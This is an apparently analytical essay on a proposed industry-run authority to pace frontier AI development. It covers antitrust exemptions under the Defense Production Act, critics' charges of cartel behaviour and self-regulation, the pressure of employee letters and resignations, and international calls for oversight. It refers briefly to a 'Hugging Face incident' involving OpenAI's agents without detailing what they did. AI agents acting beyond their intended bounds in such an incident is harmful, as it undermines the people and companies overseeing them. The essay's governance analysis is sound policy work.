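The Defense Production Act offers a way to do this without a new law. Under section 708, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. Companies then have a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. The government used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. However, Congress wrote the Act mainly to increase production, so using it to slow production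 would probably lead to a legal challenge. The president would also have to believe that frontier AI was a threat, and in mid-September Trump was dismissing such warnings as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their suspicion is justified for most of the authority's reported plans. Developers can report incidents, write tests and certify auditors without an exemption, as long as they do so openly and treat rivals fairly. Each company can also slow down on its own. Antitrust law is an obstacle mainly to a joint slowdown, which is not among the authority's reported functions.

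### Starting without the state

There is still a reasonable case for a private body. Congress was moving slowly before the midterm elections, and the White House had asked the companies to go first. A private authority could begin work on tests while lawmakers argued, and Congress could later make its standards compulsory, as it did for the electricity grid. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), where it offers to help industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose them.

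A private body might also be harder for a president to misuse. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator controlled by the White House. But this argument also calls for independence from the companies, which a body would lack if its founders chose its leaders, funded it and decided what it tested, even if the government stayed out.

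Smaller developers fear that the founders will write rules to suit themselves. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. The authority's supporters can reply that its first evaluations would probably cover only a few very capable models. That protects small developers from the early costs, but they may then have no part in writing rules they have to meet later. For example, OpenAI could meet a requirement to monitor how customers use a model, but a developer that publishes its weights and doesn't know who has downloaded them could not. The founders could answer much of this criticism, with little sacrifice, by giving such developers seats on the standards committees before their models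 are capable enough to be evaluated.

Other critics worry that the authority would take the place of a law. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new organisations in response to public concern without necessarily solving the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed the rules.

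The companies can answer that they first sought a body with government oversight, and that Amodei later proposed legislation in November. This is good evidence that Anthropic, at least, does not see the authority as a replacement for law. The answer would be more convincing if all three founders wrote into the authority's charter that they support a statute. Otherwise, a member could cite the authority's existence when lobbying against a bill.

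The authority would also have no power over companies that stay out. A careful member might delay a model while Moonshot or another outsider released something similar. Supporters could fairly reply that a body covering only the founders would still cover much of the danger, since the Hugging Face incident involved OpenAI's agents. Large customers could also put pressure on some outsiders by requiring certified audits. But neither covering the founders nor customer pressure would help much with a foreign developer that gives its model away, or with a founder that decides to leave.

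### Pressure from employees and the public

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This request was different from a call for an industry standards body. The letter also cannot have prompted Hassabis's proposal, which he had made two weeks earlier, or the Treasury-backed plan, which was already under review.

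The letter probably helped change what chief executives were willing to say. In September, Amodei used its phrase, linked to it, and argued for slowing the growth of capabilities. His own reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. The letter may have mattered less to him than these events, but it showed that many of the people building the models would support a slower pace.

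Employees have leverage because skilled researchers are hard to replace. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits do this. His account flatters his own company, but the incentive is plausible. Resignations can also show companies that researchers care about safety. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and the former Google DeepMind researcher Bilal Chughtai said on 14 September that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September.

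The resignations did not cause the talks, which had already begun, but they may have made OpenAI keener to announce the talks. Foreign governments were also adding to the pressure. On 22 September, Stan reports, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Trump, who had been dismissing the warnings, published the accord a week later. So much happened that month that it is impossible to tell how much any one event changed his mind.

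Public pressure seems to have produced promises more readily than the power to enforce them. It could embarrass a company that said nothing, and each company could respond by signing the accord or inviting examiners in on its own terms. Agreeing on who may stop a release is harder, because every founding company would have to accept that the authority might stop one of its own releases.
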